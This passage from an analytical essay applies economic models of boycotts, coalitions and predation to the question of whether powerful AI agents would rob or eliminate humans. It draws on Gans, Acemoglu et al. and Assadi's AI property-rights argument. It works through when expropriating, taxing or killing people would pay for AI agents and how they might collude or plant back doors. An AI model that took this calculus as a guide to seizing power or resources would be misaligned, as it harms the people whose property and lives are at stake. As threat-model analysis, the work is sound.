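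Guilds dealt with this by punishing members who broke a boycott. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home town, so an offender risked losing a good income. Flemish rules of 1240 forbade other merchants to let an offender sell, lodge or eat with them, with a fine of 5 shillings for anyone who did. In 1343, during a Genoese boycott of Tabriz in Persia, a sick merchant went home by the shortest route, which ran through the city. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which dropped the matter because the son had carried no goods.

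### The historical evidence

*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* describes several boycotts. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on Jewish traders from 5% to 10%. They took their goods to Tunisia instead, and he removed the increase after a year.

After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, German towns stopped exporting grain and other food to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. Famine broke out, and Norway gave in. Merchants from Bremen had refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of every German trading office abroad.

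The most informative case is Bruges, because the same city dealt with German merchants who were organized in different ways at different times.

- **1280:** After repeated abuses, the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg. Bruges made an agreement two years later. It then respected the rights of the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose local office had no power over Germans outside Bruges.
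- **1307–1309:** The Germans boycotted the city alone. By this time their towns had learned to enforce a boycott on each other, and Bruges kept its promises for decades.
- **1358:** The Hansa, by then a formal league of German towns, threatened to expel permanently any town or merchant that broke its boycott. Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, a member, which refused. The city came to terms in 1360.

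This sequence fits the theory well, though Bruges and its trade also changed in other ways over 80 years. A boycott could fail to keep a ruler honest. The ruler of Tabriz confiscated Genoese goods in 1340, and four years later he promised compensation to end the boycott that followed. Genoese traders hurried back, and attackers robbed and killed many of them. The Italians then refused to accept a later ruler's promise alone.

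Economists disagree about how much the guilds needed to force their members to keep to a boycott. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, point out that guilds usually boycotted cities that refused to pay compensation, and show that if merchants hold out for compensation, each has his own reason to comply.

Von der Fehr and Harbord also question the claim that victims cannot deter the city on their own. In the original model, a city that neglects 5% of its traders saves 5% of its protection costs, even though the last traders add almost nothing to the trade it has to protect. If the city saved only the extra cost of protecting those traders, it would save almost nothing, and the victims' threat to stay away could be enough to deter it. But they accept that this threat fails in the case most like a strong agent expropriating people, where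 the city gains by seizing goods outright, as Tabriz did.

Ogilvie (2014) argues in *The Economics of Guilds* that guilds mainly made money for their members at everyone else's expense. Political elites enforced the guilds' privileges in return for a share of the profits. Greif acknowledges in his chapter that the Hansa later crushed rival traders. A group that can organize a boycott may protect its own members and still help a ruler exploit other people.

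### Robbing one group and paying another

A ruler can also stop people from acting together by harming only some of them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats keeping a ruler within limits as a coordination problem among citizens with different interests. In his model, a ruler can keep power while robbing some citizens as long as enough of the others support him.

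In a simple example, two groups can overthrow a ruler only if both resist, and each group loses 1 by resisting. The ruler takes 4 from group A, gives 1 of it to group B and keeps 3. If both groups resisted, A would recover its 4 and gain 3 overall, but B would lose 1 by resisting and also lose the 1 it received. B therefore doesn't resist, and neither does A, because it cannot win alone.

The ruler may even succeed in taking 4 from each group. Each would gain 3 if both resisted, but a group that resists alone loses another 1. Neither will resist unless it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to join in.

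A ruler doesn't always gain by dividing people. The political science blog Duck of Minerva describes a model by Brenton in which a conqueror who stirs up conflict gets a larger share of what people produce, but they produce less because they are fighting. The conqueror gains by turning groups against each other if they are already divided, but would generally prefer a united population. This result depends on the conqueror wanting what people produce. A conqueror who mainly wants their land loses much less when they fight.

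### What helps people resist together

*Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) tested a similar situation in the laboratory. A leader chose whether to take money from a victim and share it with a beneficiary. Joint resistance succeeded 15% of the time when the players could send only restricted messages, and 58% when they could write freely.

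In another experiment, Cason and Mui found that the leader left the other players alone in 7% of cases when they could not communicate, and in 25% to 37% of cases when they could exchange non-binding messages. If everyone cared only about their own earnings, such messages should have made no difference, so some players seem to have been willing to resist for the sake of others. Most leaders still took the money, and people lose far more in a failed revolt than in a laboratory game.

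These experiments used individuals, but in politics the players are usually groups. When Cason and Mui replaced each individual with a group in a repeated version of the game, leaders attacked and the others resisted as often as when individuals played.

People also need to agree on what counts as an abuse. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can enforce rules without a government by refusing to cooperate with those who break them. This requires people to have a reason to take part and a shared standard for what deserves punishment. The standard works better if it is clear, stable and public, and applies to everyone. The Hansa seems to have learned this in Bruges, where the agreement of 1360 spelled out the merchants' privileges in enough detail to prevent one-sided readings.

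England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which Weingast uses as a case, fits both parts of this account. In the early 1680s, Charles II moved against the Whigs with the support of their rivals, the Tories. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, and leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then gave both parties the same way to recognize a breach by listing things the Crown could not do, such as raise taxes without Parliament's consent.

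A strong agent that wants to avoid joint resistance should therefore prefer abuses that people can disagree about. It might raise a fee or reinterpret an old contract instead of openly confiscating property, or start with a group that others dislike.

### What it costs to control a crowd

The ruler in the first example could control people for free. If he has to pay for guards, walls and informers, his best choice depends on how the cost rises with the number of people.

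| Yearly cost of control | Best number of people | Ruler's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 60 in total, however many people there are | 100 | 40 |
| 0.25 per person | 64 | 80 |
| 0.001 times the square of the number of people | 75 | 93 |

A fixed cost affects whether the ruler controls people at all, but not how many he would like to have. If this cost is 60 a year, a community of fewer than 14 people would cost him more than he could take from it, so he would do better to leave it alone. Larger communities don't have this protection because he can spread the cost over more people.

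Costs that rise with the number of people protect them from enslavement by making it less profitable. But if the ruler is already in control, these costs give him a reason to keep fewer people. A cost that rises with the square of the population might reflect the number of pairs who could plot together, since doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Killing can also have fixed costs. If replacing a person gained the ruler 0.5 a year, then with a discount factor of 0.95 it would be worth spending up to 10 to kill her. A weapon that cost 1,000 to develop and almost nothing to use would not be worth developing to kill 50 people, which would gain the ruler 500, but it would be worth developing to kill 225, which would gain 2,250. A calculation for one person would not show this, because the gain of 10 is far less than the cost of the weapon.

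More people can also put up a stronger fight, but a larger plot is harder to keep secret. If each member has a 1% chance of informing on the others, somebody betrays a plot of 3 people about 3% of the time and a plot of 50 about 39%. A ruler can raise these odds by rewarding informers or reading people's messages, which may cost him less than hiring enough guards to defeat a revolt.

### When nobody needs the people who boycott

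Large numbers make people less safe when the ruler can deal with them separately, because each person is then worth less to him, he can pay some to stand aside while he robs others, and he spends less per victim on weapons and surveillance. When people can act together, large numbers make them safer, because the ruler risks losing everything they produce and has to prepare for a larger revolt. But the threat to stop working or trading protects them only while he wants what they produce.

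The threat of a boycott can fail even when the people making it are still useful. In the trading example, the city cleared 600 a year from foreign traders. Suppose it could clear 590 from some other business if they left. A complete boycott would then cost it only 10 a year, worth 90 today. Cheating all 100 traders would save it 400, so it would come out well ahead even if the guild noticed at once and every trader obeyed the boycott. To deter the city, the traders would have to be worth at least 44 a year more to it than the other business.

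A boycott's success also depends on which side can hold out longer. Norway gave in because it needed food from the German towns. If the strong agent controls the food supply, as a ruler who owns all the land does, people who stop working go hungry long before he does. Savings, land of their own or outside help would let them hold out longer.

People whose work nobody wants can still threaten to revolt or to destroy things the ruler values. But carrying out the threat is much more dangerous than staying at home, and the threat gives the ruler a reason to disarm or kill them first.

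## Several strong agents: rivalry and coalitions

A second strong agent can protect people if they can flee to it, much as the merchants who left Bruges in 1280 could take their trade to Aardenburg. In Thompson's model, people can flee to a rival AI. But a second agent can also rob people, or help the first agent rob them. Whether people are safer with many strong agents depends largely on what those agents can do to each other.

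### The jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy without property rights. Everyone has a known rank in strength. A stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one holds without losing anything, and the weak cannot form alliances. Each agent can consume only a limited amount. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which nobody wants to take anything from someone weaker.

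One can construct such an equilibrium by letting the strongest agent take what it likes best, then the next strongest, and so on. Suppose there are 100 units of food, and a woman who needs 8 lives beside a strong agent that can use 60. The agent leaves 40, so she survives. If a second such agent arrives, the two take everything and she starves. If the first agent's appetite has no limit, it takes all 100, and a second agent makes no difference to her. With only one kind of good, adding another agent stronger than she is can never help her.

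Under standard assumptions, the jungle equilibrium is Pareto efficient, because the weak could have more only if someone stronger had less. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which people choose houses in order of strength, and everyone gets the same house as in a market where the strongest people have the most gold. Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise, meant to expose the implicit message that economics students receive about markets.

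Efficiency is less certain once goods have to be produced. Piccione notes that a strong agent may have several ways to make what it wants and no reason to pick the one that leaves the most for others. For example, an AI that could power its computers equally well from desert or farmland might cover the farmland, even though using the desert would have left people with food.

### Why an AI might not seek power

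The jungle model takes strength as given. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) asks whether an AI that wants only to make paperclips would choose to become strong. The AI starts with no power to take anything from anyone, and becoming stronger uses up resources.

Suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest. Becoming strong enough to rob a fraction *y* of them costs the AI 40*y*². Its net gain is

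100*y* − 40*y*²,

which keeps rising until *y* = 1. The AI therefore robs everyone and clears 60. If the cost were 100*y*², it would stop at *y* = 0.5, clear 25 and leave the stronger half of the population alone. In either case, it has to rob the weakest people first to pay for the strength it needs to rob the others.

Gans then adds two assumptions about how an AI improves itself.

- It can do so only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
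- To gain power, it needs an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI now faces the problem that people faced when they built it. Gans says a control problem exists when a new AI has different interests from the agent that switches it on, is stronger than that agent, and wants more resources than that agent and everyone weaker hold. An AI built to gain power meets all three conditions. It would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power instead of making paperclips, so the paperclip AI does better to leave it switched off.

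It can still safely build a research AI, since an AI with no power cannot seize anything. The research AI will not build a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason. Gans concludes that these AIs would have to trade for resources and could not make people worse off.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could solve the problem by giving its offspring the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. He doubts it, because the offspring could never be certain it had finished the job and might keep gathering power just in case. But he accepts that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself while remaining a single agent with the same goals, since it would then have no separate offspring to fear. He presents his result as a set of conditions that would give some reassurance if they held, not as grounds for complacency.

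The argument also assumes that the power-seeking AI would certainly keep everything for itself. Suppose the paperclip AI has 10 units of resources and would get 1,000 if it built a power-seeking AI that obeyed it. Building one then increases its expected resources if the chance of obedience is above 1%. The model also leaves out rival AIs. If a rival has already built a power-seeking AI, holding back no longer keeps the paperclip AI's resources safe, and building one of its own might.

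Dictators face a similar problem with capable subordinates. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, survey work that explains dictators' choice of loyalists for jobs that require competence as a way to survive coups and other threats to their rule. This fits Gans's argument, but dictators also keep armies, whose generals are well placed to overthrow them. A ruler with no army would have little defence against rivals and rebels.

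Even if the AI only trades, some people could end up worse off. An AI that buys up farmland at the market price pays the landowners but makes food more expensive for everyone else. As in Coles and Hammond's model, people without land could starve even though nobody had robbed them.

### Pillage by coalitions

In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) lets agents join forces. In his pillage games, any coalition can rob a less powerful one without using up resources or risking failure. He looks for a stable set of divisions of wealth, which represents a balance of power that arises without courts or police.

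In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth. Suppose three agents own 50, 25 and 25. The rich agent is stronger than either of the others alone. If it robs one of them, it will have 75 and can then rob the other, so the other has reason to defend the first victim. Their combined 50 is just enough to hold off the rich agent. If the three owned 52, 24 and 24, the rich agent could take everything.

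This protection requires bystanders to join in. In the model in *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015), numbers matter most and wealth breaks ties, but the robbers need a majority only among those directly affected, so two people can rob a third while 97 others look on. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) found in *Asymmetric majority pillage games* that when three agents differ in intrinsic power, there may be no stable set, and so no lasting balance.

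### Coalitions that hold together

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies what happens when a coalition can eliminate everyone outside it, for example by killing or exiling them. Eliminated agents lose their power permanently. The survivors can then turn on each other, because they cannot make binding promises.

Each agent has a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, a coalition can eliminate the others if it holds more than half the total power. In the simplest version of the model, the survivors divide a fixed quantity of resources in proportion to their power, so each wants to belong to the weakest coalition that can win and last.

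A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup strong enough to expel the other members would itself be self-enforcing. We can find the self-enforcing coalitions by checking the smallest first.

1. An agent on its own is self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to expel.
2. A pair is not, unless the two are exactly equal, because the stronger one will eliminate the weaker.
3. Three agents are self-enforcing if none is stronger than the other two together. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of those two would then be eliminated, so it refuses to take part.
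4. In a larger group, one looks for smaller coalitions that are self-enforcing and hold more than half of the power. If there are any, the weakest of them takes over. If there are none, everyone stays.

Acemoglu and his co-authors reach the same answer both from a list of axioms and from a game in which agents propose coalitions and vote on them.

The table applies the rule to strong agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5, and to a group of people who act as one.

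| Strong agents | People's power | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | No people present | All three agents |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 | The three agents |
| 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Agents 3 and 4, and the people |
| 4, 5 | 2 | Both agents and the people |
| 4, 5 | 0.5 | Agent 5 alone |

If three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, none of them is eliminated, because if two eliminated the third, the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. If people with a power of 0.5 are also present, the three agents eliminate them, because the agents can keep peace among themselves without the people and would have more to share.

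People with a power of 2 are safer. Alongside two agents with powers of 4 and 5, they survive because the stronger of any pair would eliminate the weaker. If agent 4 helped agent 5 eliminate the people, agent 5 would eliminate agent 4 next. This protects the people only if their power is greater than the difference between the two agents' powers, which is 1. If the people had a power of only 0.5, they and agent 4 together would be weaker than agent 5, which would eliminate them both.

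If agent 3 is there too, it joins agent 4 and the people to eliminate agent 5. Their combined power is 9 out of 14, and none of the three is stronger than the other two together. Agents 3 and 4 prefer this to ruling with agent 5, because a weaker partner takes a smaller share.

In an example from Acemoglu and his co-authors, being the strongest is also dangerous. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker agents eliminate the strongest. It could dominate any two of them, so no two will accept it as a partner. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, however, the three stronger agents eliminate the weakest. Being very strong or very weak therefore doesn't determine whether an agent survives, unless one agent is stronger than all the others combined.

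The number of agents also matters. When agents have almost equal power, self-enforcing coalitions have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on. Seven agents can stay together because three of them are too weak to expel the other four, and a coalition of four, five or six would not last. If an eighth arrives, seven of them can expel the remaining one and stay together.

### How secure this protection is

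People lose some of this protection if they don't act as one. Suppose the people beside agents 4 and 5 are five separate groups with power 0.4 each. Three groups are enough to stop agent 5 from dominating agent 4, since 4 + 1.2 is more than 5. The two agents and three of the groups can therefore eliminate the other two groups and share what those two had. The total human power is still 2, but two fifths of the people die.

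Changes in strength can also end the protection. If agent 5's power grows to 6.1, it is stronger than agent 4 and the people combined, and it eliminates both. Fearon's argument about rising powers suggests that agent 4 and the people might attack agent 5 before this happens. But once they had eliminated agent 5, agent 4 would eliminate the people.

Better defences can make people less safe. When attackers need just over half of the total power, the people are safe only because the strong agents are a danger to each other. If agents 4 and 5 eliminated the people, agent 5 would have 56% of the remaining power and could then eliminate agent 4. If attackers instead need 60%, agent 5 can no longer do this. The two agents can then safely eliminate the people, because together they hold 82% of the total power.

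These results assume that eliminating people is free and that people produce nothing. In the case with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 0.5, the people's share is 4% of the resources. If their presence adds more than about 4% to the total, or if killing them costs more than their share is worth, the agents do better by leaving them alone. The coalition model shows when strong agents could agree to eliminate people, but whether they would gain from it still depends on the costs and benefits in the replacement condition.

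### How weak people can protect each other's property

Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017), in *Political Economy of Redistribution*, study a society that redistributes property by voting. Some players have a veto, so nobody can take their property without their consent. A veto might belong to a court, a council or armed individuals. Players without a veto may still protect each other, because each expects to lose property later if the others lose theirs now.

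In their leading example, five players divide 10 units of wealth, and any change needs three votes. Player 5 has a veto and makes the proposals, while players 1 to 4 start with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. If the players voted only once, player 5 could take everything from players 3 and 4 with the support of players 1 and 2, who would lose nothing. But players 1 and 2 know that player 5 could then take their property in a later vote, so they refuse.

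Player 5 can still get something. In one possible outcome, players 1, 2 and 3 end up with 3 units each, player 4 with none and player 5 with 1, and nothing changes after that. To take more, player 5 needs two other votes, at least one of them from player 1, 2 or 3. All three refuse because robbing one of them would lead to losses for the other two.

More generally, if there are *n* players and a change needs *k* votes, a group of

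*n* − *k* + 1

players without vetoes can block it. In a stable division, such players form groups of this size with equal wealth inside each group, and anyone left over has nothing. Richer players may also protect poorer ones, since taking from the poor can set off a redistribution in which the rich lose as well. Poorer players don't protect richer ones in this way.

Giving one more person a veto can make the others less safe. Suppose player 1 gets a veto after the division above has settled. Player 1 no longer needs the others' protection and so has no reason to protect them. Players 1 and 5 now need only one more vote to take from players 2 and 3, and player 4, who has nothing to lose, will supply it. In one possible outcome, player 1 has 4 units, player 5 has 3, and the other three have 1 each.

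If the strong players are the ones with vetoes, this is directly relevant to whether the weak are safer when there are many strong players. The answer below is for five players with three votes required.

| Strong players | Weak votes they need | What the weak can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Three of the four can protect equal holdings |
| 2 | 1 | All three can protect equal holdings |
| 3 | 0 | Nothing |

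Two strong players cannot rob three weak ones who have equal wealth. But if one weak player has nothing while another has something, the strong players can buy the poor one's vote. Three strong players don't need anyone else's vote, so they take everything.

The protection also depends on people being patient enough to care about being robbed later. With 10 units of wealth, the discount factor must be above 11/12, or about 0.92. The model treats wealth as indivisible units. If the strong could take much smaller amounts at a time, people would have to be more patient, or vote more often, to keep the same protection. Diermeier and colleagues note that without more patience or more frequent votes, the players with vetoes could end up with everything.

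Finally, everyone in the model obeys the voting rule. A strong agent that can ignore a vote doesn't need weak people's support unless they can do something else for it, such as help it fight a rival or keep its factories running.

### Several rulers taxing the same people

Rivalry among strong agents can leave people with less even if nobody is killed. In the earlier tax example, where each percentage point of tax cuts a surplus of 100 by 1 unit, a single ruler takes 50%. Now suppose several rulers tax the same people, each setting its own rate without coordinating.

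| Rulers | Rate each charges | Total tax | Rulers' combined income | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 22 | 11 |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 19 | 6 |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | 8 | 1 |

With *n* rulers, each sets a tax rate of 1/(*n* + 1) and people keep 100/(*n* + 1)². When one ruler raises its rate, people produce less and every ruler's income falls, but the ruler that raised its rate considers only its own loss. Each has a smaller encompassing interest in what people produce than a single ruler would. They would all earn more by agreeing to tax less.

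If the ten rulers instead divide the territory so that each controls a tenth of the people, each charges 50% and people keep 25 in total. If people can move between territories, rulers who don't collude may have to charge less to attract them. So ten rulers can be much worse for people than one or somewhat better, depending on whether the rulers share subjects or compete for them.

Rivals can also make a patient agent act like an impatient one. In an earlier example, an AI taxes people instead of robbing them if its discount factor is at least 0.74. Suppose its discount factor is 0.99, but each year a rival has a 15% chance of taking everything and leaving nothing for anyone to collect later. The AI's effective discount factor is then 0.99 × 0.85 ≈ 0.84, so it still taxes. A second such rival lowers this to about 0.72, and the AI does better to rob people before the others do. Agents that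 would each be stationary bandits if alone can therefore become roving bandits because they fear one another.

One solution is for each agent to have a secure claim on particular people's output. Leeson's caravan traders had such a claim after paying villagers in advance.

### When a race makes people too expensive

Two agents competing for control may give up things that either would keep if it had no rival. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of resources. Keeping a group of people alive takes 1 unit, and they are worth 5 units to the agent, perhaps because it might need them later. If it has no rival, it keeps them alive.

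Now suppose the agent has an equally strong rival, and the winner of their conflict will gain 100,000. Each agent's chance of winning equals its share of their combined military spending. If the agent spends 1 of its 1,000 units on keeping people alive and 999 on weapons, while the rival spends all 1,000 on weapons, the agent's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 49.975%. That lowers its expected gain by about 25, five times what the people are worth to it, so it lets them die.

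The rival makes the same calculation, so both agents end up with a 50% chance of winning and no people. Each would have been better off if both had kept their people alive. They could agree to do so, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

More rivals don't necessarily make this worse. With 20 equally strong agents competing for the same prize, an agent that spends 1 unit on people loses about 4.75 units on average. This is slightly less than the people are worth to it, so it keeps them. Each agent's chance of winning is already small, so reducing its budget by a thousandth lowers that chance by less than it would with fewer rivals.

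A race between agents can also protect people who help an agent win, such as the Highland tenants who once fought for their clan chiefs. Rivalry only hurts people who can neither fight nor produce anything useful in a war, because it leaves agents with fewer resources to spare for supporting them.

### When many strong agents act as one

Several strong agents may offer people no more protection than a single one. The simplest case is when one agent is stronger than all the others combined. If three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest can eliminate the other two, so it doesn't have to worry about what they will do.

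Agents with the same goals may also act as one. If agents 4 and 5 are copies that care equally about the same result, neither gains by eliminating the other. They no longer need the people with a power of 2 to keep the peace between them. Copies with selfish goals can still be rivals, because each wants resources for itself.

Binding agreements have a similar effect. If agents 4 and 5 can make a deal that neither can break, they can eliminate the people and divide everything. But agent 4 would do better by making such a deal with the people. Together they have a power of 6, against 5 for the other agent, and if they shared resources in proportion to power, agent 4 would get 67% instead of 44%. People therefore have reason to worry if strong agents can make binding promises to each other but not to people.

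Strong agents can also cooperate on taxes, which can help or hurt the people they tax. If two rulers who tax the same people agree on a joint rate, they will choose 50% instead of the combined 67% they would charge separately, and people will keep more than twice as much. But if the rulers had separate territories and people could move between them, the same agreement would leave people with no lower-tax territory to move to.

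## Would taking from the unproductive endanger everyone's property?

In most of the arguments so far, strong agents spare people because people make something useful or because strong agents need their help against a rival. Salib and Goldstein's proposal, for example, works only while AIs want to buy human labour. Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have reason to leave people their property even if people produced nothing and lived entirely on rents and dividends.

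Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. His *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AIs refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own, if they keep fairly consistent goals from one situation to the next. He defended the proposal in February 2026 in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. AIs that owned property under the same law as people would lose something if that law broke down.

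The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects robots to become better than people at almost all tasks, so that almost all pay for work goes to robots or their owners. In 2009, he compared living among such robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has no skills to sell there, so she cares less about what the locals value than about whether they will rob her. Hanson thought people could be safe among far more capable robots if the robots applied the same laws to people as to each other.

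Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on falling wages, adds that newer models will make AIs obsolete too, so AIs would have reason not to set a precedent that the strong may rob the obsolete. He suggests that similar worries help explain why nobody confiscates the wealth of everyone over 80.

### The argument in five steps

Assadi's reasoning depends on five premises.

1. AIs will rely on secure property to trade, invest and save.
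2. If some AIs rob people, other owners will feel less safe, and they will work and invest less.
3. The robbers cannot avoid this by promising to rob only people, because nobody can be sure they will stop there.
4. AIs would lose more from this insecurity than they would gain from the robbery.
5. There are many AIs, and they cannot act as one.

Assadi calls the security of property a focal point, meaning an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. He thinks it doesn't depend on affection for the owner or fear of her. He also doubts that respect for property is a human instinct that AIs would lack. Many hunter-gatherers make successful hunters share their meat, and they have sometimes killed those who refused. But those groups had also settled on a rule, which was to take the meat.

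### How much fear it would take

A simple calculation shows when AIs would lose more than they gain. Let *h* be the share of all property that people own. Suppose AIs seize it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each of them already has. An AI that owned 1 unit now owns 1/(1 − *h*). If the robbery also creates a probability *x* that this AI will later lose everything, it can expect to keep

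(1 − *x*) / (1 − *h*).

This is less than the 1 unit it started with if *x* > *h*. So robbing people makes an AI worse off on average only if the extra risk to its own property is larger than the share of property that people hold.

| People's share of all property | An AI that owned 1 now owns | Extra risk needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Over 90% |
| 50% | 2 | Over 50% |
| 10% | 1.11 | Over 10% |
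| 1% | 1.01 | Over 1% |

Fear for their own property would hardly restrain AIs while people still own nearly everything, but it could restrain them once people own very little. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn more than people and invest it. Until then, people would need some other protection, such as being useful or able to fight.

The deterrent would be stronger if the seizure also reduced investment. If taking the 1% of property that people own lowered the value of everything by 2%, AIs would lose even if none of them feared being next. But seizing only 1% of property might not frighten anyone.

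Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose total wealth he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily beat them in a war. Assadi thinks other Americans refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because expropriation on that scale would destroy trust in property. His explanation is plausible because the gain would be small. Alaska's wealth is less than 1% of the country's, and shared among roughly 340 million people it would come to about $3,000 each, so even a slight extra risk to everyone's property would outweigh it.

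Filan replied that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan, so he would have reason to worry. Alaskans also work, and they would resist. None of this need hold for people in a world where AIs are far more capable and do everything useful. Assadi answered that weak groups can still do a lot of damage, as insurgents often have, though he did not want his argument to depend on this.

### Where the robbers would stop

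Filan suggested that AIs could distinguish owners who do useful work from owners who don't. If the AIs took property only from those who don't, an AI that still works would not need to fear for its own property, because the others would want its work to continue.

Assadi asked Filan to imagine three kinds of AI. The weakest, type A, still has a job, but new models will one day make it as unproductive as people. It will still own what it has saved, so if the unproductive can lose all their property, type A has reason to object now. Assadi added, as speculation, that AIs might want to retire. Filan pointed out that anyone building an AI to do work would prefer that it not want to retire.

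This reply requires AI progress to continue long after AIs have overtaken people, and it requires AIs to be patient. If an AI expects to become obsolete in 30 years and has an annual discount factor of 0.95, a loss at that time counts about a fifth as much as a loss today. An extra 10% risk of losing everything then is equivalent to a risk of about 2% now. That would deter the AI from taking people's property only if people owned less than about 2% of all property. With a discount factor of 0.99, the equivalent risk is about 7%.

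An AI may also be able to avoid becoming old and rich. One that wants paperclips can spend its wages on them as it earns them, or leave its savings to a newer model with the same goal. It might instead be upgraded and never become obsolete. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought it would be easier with AIs, because engineers can design them for it, while the brain did not evolve to accept new parts.

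Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the poem that begins "First they came", to show how the line between who is safe and who is targeted can move. Niemöller initially supported Hitler, misjudging where the persecution would stop, and turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. But AIs that could defend each other would not have to trust each other's intentions. In the coalition model, three agents of similar strength can eliminate a much weaker group and then live safely together.

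### Strikes by weaker AIs

Filan also imagined a group of AIs that does 60% of all work and will never be obsolete. Weaker AIs do the other 40%, and people do none. If people's property were taken, the strongest AIs would have no reason to fear losing theirs next. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might be afraid, and might go on strike or demand higher pay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weaker AIs earn 40 units a year and that taking people's property would bring the strongest AIs 5 units a year. If the robbery leads the weaker AIs to demand 15% more pay, the raise costs the strongest 6 units a year, so the robbery isn't worthwhile. If the weaker AIs demand only 10% more, the raise costs 4 units a year and the strongest gain by robbing people. The strongest break even at a raise of 12.5%.

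The strongest AIs could also give the weaker ones 2 of the 5 units they took, and many might accept, as the favoured group does in Weingast's model. A strike by the weaker AIs would be as hard to sustain as the merchants' boycotts, because each would do better by continuing to work.

Filan raised the more dangerous possibility that the strongest AIs might kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which a human conqueror cannot do with captured land. Assadi answered that weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own computers, which are easier to destroy than land. Filan expected valuable computers to be better protected, and they agreed that the question was open. Assadi also suggested that small, cheap models might always be best for some simple jobs, so the strongest AIs would have to replace any they killed. That would give them a reason to keep small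 models, but it would help people only if the small models refused to tolerate people being robbed.

### If AIs can act together

A single AI far ahead of everyone else would not need other owners, so it would have no reason to avoid frightening them by taking property. Assadi accepts that property rights would not protect people from such an AI. He thinks one could arise from a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips.

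Whether this happens depends on a number *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research. But that research also had growing supplies of chips and data, which AIs would lack during an explosion, so he puts the chance of one at only 5–10%. He says the estimates of *r* are extremely noisy. If there is no explosion, he expects AIs to enter the economy gradually, because they are much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

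Many separate AIs could be just as dangerous as a single one if they coordinated perfectly. Assadi doubts that they will, because hidden information and commitment problems would affect them too. AIs could show each other their code, but a neural network's behaviour is hard to predict from its contents. They could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one side might hide a back door in it, and a less capable side might be unable to check for one.

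These are good reasons to doubt that AIs would coordinate perfectly, but robbing people may require much less coordination. The AIs would have to agree on one target and trust each other to stop afterwards, and people are easy to tell apart from AIs. Assadi replies that most obvious divisions between groups never lead to war, and that alliances could include both people and AIs.

He also argues that large differences in the ability to coordinate don't usually lead to robbery. A man who sells ice cream on a beach may understand little about how Amazon is organized, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. But the police would stop Amazon if it tried, and Amazon doesn't control the police. The comparison is reassuring only if the strongest AIs are also restrained by something they don't control.

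Filan thought that people's treatment of animals was a better comparison. Assadi replied, following the researcher Katja Grace, that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might hire them to clean the inside of pipes. People understand trade, so he expects AIs to include them in at least the simpler parts of the AIs' economy.

Filan answered that pigs don't understand trade but do seem to understand not wanting to die, and that people kill them anyway. Assadi objected that animals don't respect one another's lives either. But in his own argument, AIs spare people because they fear what stronger AIs will do to them, whether or not people have behaved well. By the same logic, people should spare pigs so that AIs will one day spare people.

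Assadi responded that most people have never thought about this, but every AI will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk eat meat, even though they have thought about powerful AIs for years. One likely reason is that they don't believe their diet will affect how an AI treats them. An AI might similarly doubt that robbing people would affect how its successors treat it.

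### Small thefts and heavy taxes

Filan worried that one theft could lead to others. Suppose each AI independently has a 0.5% chance of deciding to take some human property. The chance that at least one does so is about 63% with 200 AIs and over 99% with 1,000. The first theft would weaken the rule against robbing people, so the next AI would have less reason to obey it.

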